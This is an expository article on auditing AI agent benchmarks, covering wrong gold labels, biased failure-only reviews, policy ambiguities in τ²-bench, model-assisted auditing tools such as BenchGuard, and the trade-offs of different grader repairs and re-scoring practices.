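A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 100 of which have wrong gold labels. A strong agent acts correctly on 810 of the 900 correctly labelled tasks. On the 100 mislabelled ones, it acts correctly on 50, repeats the annotator's mistake on 40 and makes some other mistake on 10. Its official score is 85%. Reading the 150 tasks marked as failures would uncover 60 wrong labels, whereas 150 random tasks would include only about 15.

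Correcting those 60 labels raises the score to 90%, because 50 failures become passes and the 40 undeserved passes stay. The agent's true success rate is 86%, so the correction moves the score from one point too low to four points too high.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise scores. They tested GPT-5.5 in four setups on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, and changed between 9 and 14 failures per setup into passes, which raised scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. These errors remained even though *VisualAgentBench* (2024), which introduced WebArena-Lite, had already corrected 39 of the tasks.

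The corrections were still useful. In one pair of setups, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions seemed to lower the agent's score from 29.7% to 26.1%. After the review, the scores were 35.2% and 34.6%, so most of the apparent drop came from the grader.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrects 106 annotations in the original benchmark, which has 1,082 questions about long documents. Zhang started with questions that one system had answered confidently but that had been scored as zero. Zhang calls this a biased slice and acknowledges that the overall error rate remains unmeasured. The corrections amount to 9.8% of the questions, but that is only the share Zhang found and changed.

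Zhang also says that errors probably remain in questions that ask for a count or a list, which the audit did not fully cover. In about 95 of those, a capable system's answer differs from the stored one, but Zhang couldn't prove the stored answer wrong and left it unchanged. Because the corrections started from cases where one system's answers differed from the stored ones, they may also favour that system over others.

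An auditor can use a random sample to estimate the error rate and a targeted search to find more errors to fix, as long as the two sets of results stay separate.

### Judging the runs and sorting the disputes

A reviewer who knows the official verdict may look for reasons to agree with it. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a paper on agents that search the web and inspect images, hid both the automated judge's decision and the model's name from the annotator, who disagreed with the judge in 3 of 100 cases. Hiding the verdict doesn't work if the sample contains only failures and the reviewers know it, which is another reason to include passes. Reviewers should also work out the right answer before they see the gold label, a precaution missing from the ConFETTI check.

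For each dispute, a reviewer can then ask:

1. Could reasonable people disagree about which outcomes are acceptable? If so, the task is defective.
2. If not, is the gold label one of the acceptable outcomes? If it isn't, the label is wrong.
3. If the task and the label are both sound, the comparison rule caused the dispute.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) separates gold actions that contradict the policy under any reading from those that follow one of several defensible readings. Gold actions that contradict the policy need new annotations, while ambiguous cases need a clearer policy or several accepted answers.

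Cao puts two of τ²-bench's airline tasks in the second group, apparently the two with delay certificates that Amazon's audit treated as plain label errors. Cao thinks the policy's wording can be read more leniently, since it allows compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling". The agents in Cao's tests mostly withheld the certificate, as Amazon's reading requires, and passed these tasks in only 1 of 24 runs. The classification matters because it determines the repair, which is a new gold action under Amazon's reading and a new sentence in the policy under Cao's.

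Repairing tasks one at a time can also create contradictions. According to Cao, τ³-Bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the policy's wording alone. Two of those tasks depend on the loophole for upgrading basic economy tickets, and after the repair, one permits the workaround while the other requires the agent to refuse it. A single sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any written later. But every airline agent reads the policy, so changing it would mean rerunning all 50 tasks.

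Cao recommends checking the policy before writing gold actions. A clause-by-clause reading of τ²-bench's airline and retail policies revealed 17 ambiguous points. The failed runs confirmed only five of them, which affected seven tasks.

### Using models to audit benchmarks

Language models can do some of the slow work of reading task files. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, the tool that found the faulty drug-list task in ScienceAgentBench. It gives a model one long prompt with a task's instructions, gold program, grading script and environment settings. The model looks for contradictions among them, merges reports that a single fix would resolve, and cites the lines that support each remaining report. Ordinary programs run some simpler checks alongside the model.

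Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on two scientific benchmarks. ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks and 12 defects that its authors had confirmed. For BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics questions, they used 50 tasks that experts had reviewed. The experts had revised 17 of them, and the researchers split those revisions into 24 separate defects.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) later tested its own tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, on the same defects. The tool is an agent that can open files and run commands. In the table, recall is the share of known defects that the tool found. Among the tool's reports on tasks with known defects, precision is the share that matched one of those defects. The figures in brackets include partial matches.

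| Benchmark | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard, Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.3% (91.7%) | not given (58.1%) |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard, five models together | 91.7% (100%) | not given |
| ScienceAgentBench | Auto Benchmark Audit, Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.3% (91.7%) | 40.7% (51.9%) |
| BIXBench | BenchGuard, Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.2% (79.2%) | 38.7% (67.7%) |
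| BIXBench | BenchGuard, five models together | 83.3% (95.8%) | not given |
| BIXBench | Auto Benchmark Audit, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5% (79.2%) | 50.0% (71.4%) |

Recall on BIXBench is a fairer test of BenchGuard than recall on ScienceAgentBench, because BenchGuard's own audit had discovered the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects. Precision is harder to interpret, because a report that matches no known defect may still be right. Tu and colleagues therefore call the figure "finding alignment" rather than precision.

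Running all five models on the 50 BIXBench tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. They produced 383 reports, of which 272 matched nothing the experts had revised. A person sorted through those in under an hour and found five tasks with a probable new defect. In one, the gold program silently drops two samples that the question never mentions. All five models reported this omission, which the expert reviewers had missed.

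At that price, there is little reason not to run this check before releasing a benchmark of this kind. But BenchGuard doesn't cover open-ended conversations, and Tu and colleagues leave web, desktop and interactive tool-use benchmarks for future work, so BenchGuard hasn't been shown to work on benchmarks like τ-bench or the phone recordings.

Someone should also read the reports before counting them as errors. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran their tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. When people checked 56 of the major-fault reports, 73% were right and another 18% were partly right. If 73% of all the major-fault reports were right, closer to 19% of tasks would have a real major fault, not counting those the tool missed. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%, but removing tasks that were merely hard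 would raise scores too.

Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every repair. When the ScienceAgentBench team fixed the faults it had confirmed, published scores changed by between −1.9 and +2.0 points, so some agents had been receiving credit they hadn't earned.

### Checking every item by hand

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), by contrast, had people check every trajectory in *ATBench*. The benchmark contains 1,000 recorded trajectories, and the model under test has to decide whether the agent in each behaved safely. Two of the five reviewers read each trajectory and its labels, and a third settled disagreements. At 10.8 minutes each, 1,000 trajectories would take 180 hours.

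The audit changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict for only 5 of the 1,000 trajectories, or 0.5%. It also corrected 165 of the more detailed labels, which describe where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm followed. Those corrections affected 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories, or 26%. The benchmark's error rate therefore depends on which labels are counted.

The figure is low partly because a program generated each trajectory from a plan that already specified whether it should be safe, and automatic filters removed inconsistent items before anyone read them. The reviewers had also helped create the benchmark and could see the existing labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with those labels.

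Gold actions for customer service seem harder to get right. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and found that 101 (17%) needed correction before release. A person also used the same kind of tool calls to complete some of the tasks that every model had failed. This is a good test of whether a task is possible, and it doesn't depend on the gold actions.

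### What each repair risks

After finding the cause of a dispute, the maintainer has to choose a repair. Replacing a wrong gold label is simple, but there are several ways to make a comparison more flexible, and each can fail in a different way. The table applies five of them to the invented restaurant booking for two people on 12 June 2026.

| Repair | In the booking example | What it may wrongly accept | What it may still reject |
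|---|---|---|---|
| Several gold answers | List "12 June 2026" as well as "2026-06-12" | A wrong value that someone adds to the list | A correct form that nobody listed |
| Schema-aware normalisation | Use the function's description to convert every date to one format | "06/12/2026", if the restaurant reads it as 6 December | A format that the converter doesn't recognise |
| Assertions on the relevant fields only | Check that the right booking exists | A run that also cancels another booking | A good outcome that the author didn't foresee |
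| Explicit forbidden actions | Fail any run that cancels a booking | Damage that nobody thought to forbid | An agent that books the wrong day, cancels and corrects it |
| LLM judge for the remainder | Ask whether the reply confirms the booking clearly | A false claim by the agent | Good work, if the judge is too strict |

Assertions and forbidden actions work best together, because assertions alone ignore side effects. Forbidding a final state, such as a change to somebody else's booking, is usually safer than forbidding an action, because the agent can still undo its own mistakes. If the calls can't run, it is better to start with normalisation and list alternatives for values such as "CHI" that no general rule can convert. A list should store complete answers. If a user would accept only Friday at 7 pm or Saturday at 8 pm, separate lists of dates and times would also accept Friday at 8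 pm.

A judge should come last, after programs have checked the facts, as in Tool-Veritas. Zhang limits the judge further by giving it the stored answer, telling it to treat that answer as correct, and asking only whether the response means the same thing. The judge never sees the document, so it can't invent a new answer. Zhang also uses the same version of the judge throughout, because an upgrade could change the scores.

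All of these repairs except forbidden actions can make a grader too loose. This is harder to notice than a grader being too strict, because few people investigate a pass. Zhang points out that a wrongly widened answer key will accept a wrong answer indefinitely.

In Zhang's benchmark, the stored answer to some questions is "Not answerable" although "none" would also be right. Zhang reviewed all 208 questions with that stored answer and widened the key to accept "none" only if the place named in the question exists and the thing asked about is definitely absent from it. A question about bicycles in a street photograph without any qualifies, but one about page 400 of a shorter document doesn't. Only 14 keys met the test. Another key passed two rounds of human review, but a program that counted the matching items then found one. Zhang now requires a check of this kind before widening any key.

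Web benchmarks have had loose graders from the start. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes tasks in which an agent must navigate to a page with a picture of a certain object. The original grader passed the agent if any image on its final page matched the object, even if the page was the wrong one. The repair added a check for features that appear only on the right kind of page.

Dong and colleagues recommend testing each grader on correct and incorrect examples. For the restaurant booking, the correct examples would include several ways of writing the date, and the incorrect ones would include a booking a week late, a table for three and a duplicate booking. After a repair, the maintainer can also regrade the saved runs and read every run whose verdict changed. In Gan and colleagues' four setups, 47 verdicts changed, and reading those runs would take about eight and a half hours.

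### Re-scoring agents and publishing the changes

Terminal-Bench now uses its version number to show what has to be redone after a repair. A change to the first number means every agent has to run again, because the instructions, tools or resources have changed. A change to the second means only the grader has changed, so the maintainers can regrade saved runs. A change to the third leaves old scores valid. Under this rule, fixing a matching error or a gold label usually requires only regrading, while fixing a task defect requires new runs. The maintainers also publish how they judged each reported issue and keep a list of changes for every task.

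*GAIA-Verified*, a corrected version of a test for general-purpose assistants, does not require agents to be run again. Its audit found 27 of 165 tasks defective. It replaced nine wrong gold answers and removed the other 18 defective tasks. It did not change the questions or the scoring program, so anyone with saved answers can recompute a score in minutes. The corrected test is smaller, and if the removed tasks covered a particular skill, that skill now counts for less.

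Re-scoring only one agent makes comparisons unfair. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent that operates browsers and other software, corrected 71 WebArena labels and replaced the benchmark's string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. The reasons were sensible, since the old rule passed some wrong answers and failed some right ones. But five copies of one model will share many errors, and a score under the new rules can't be compared with another agent's score under the old ones.

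Publishing the individual changes lets outsiders check for this kind of problem. For each of the 106 corrections, Zhang provides the old and new annotations, nearly always with the page or calculation that supports the change. A reader who disagrees with a correction can reverse it and recompute the score.
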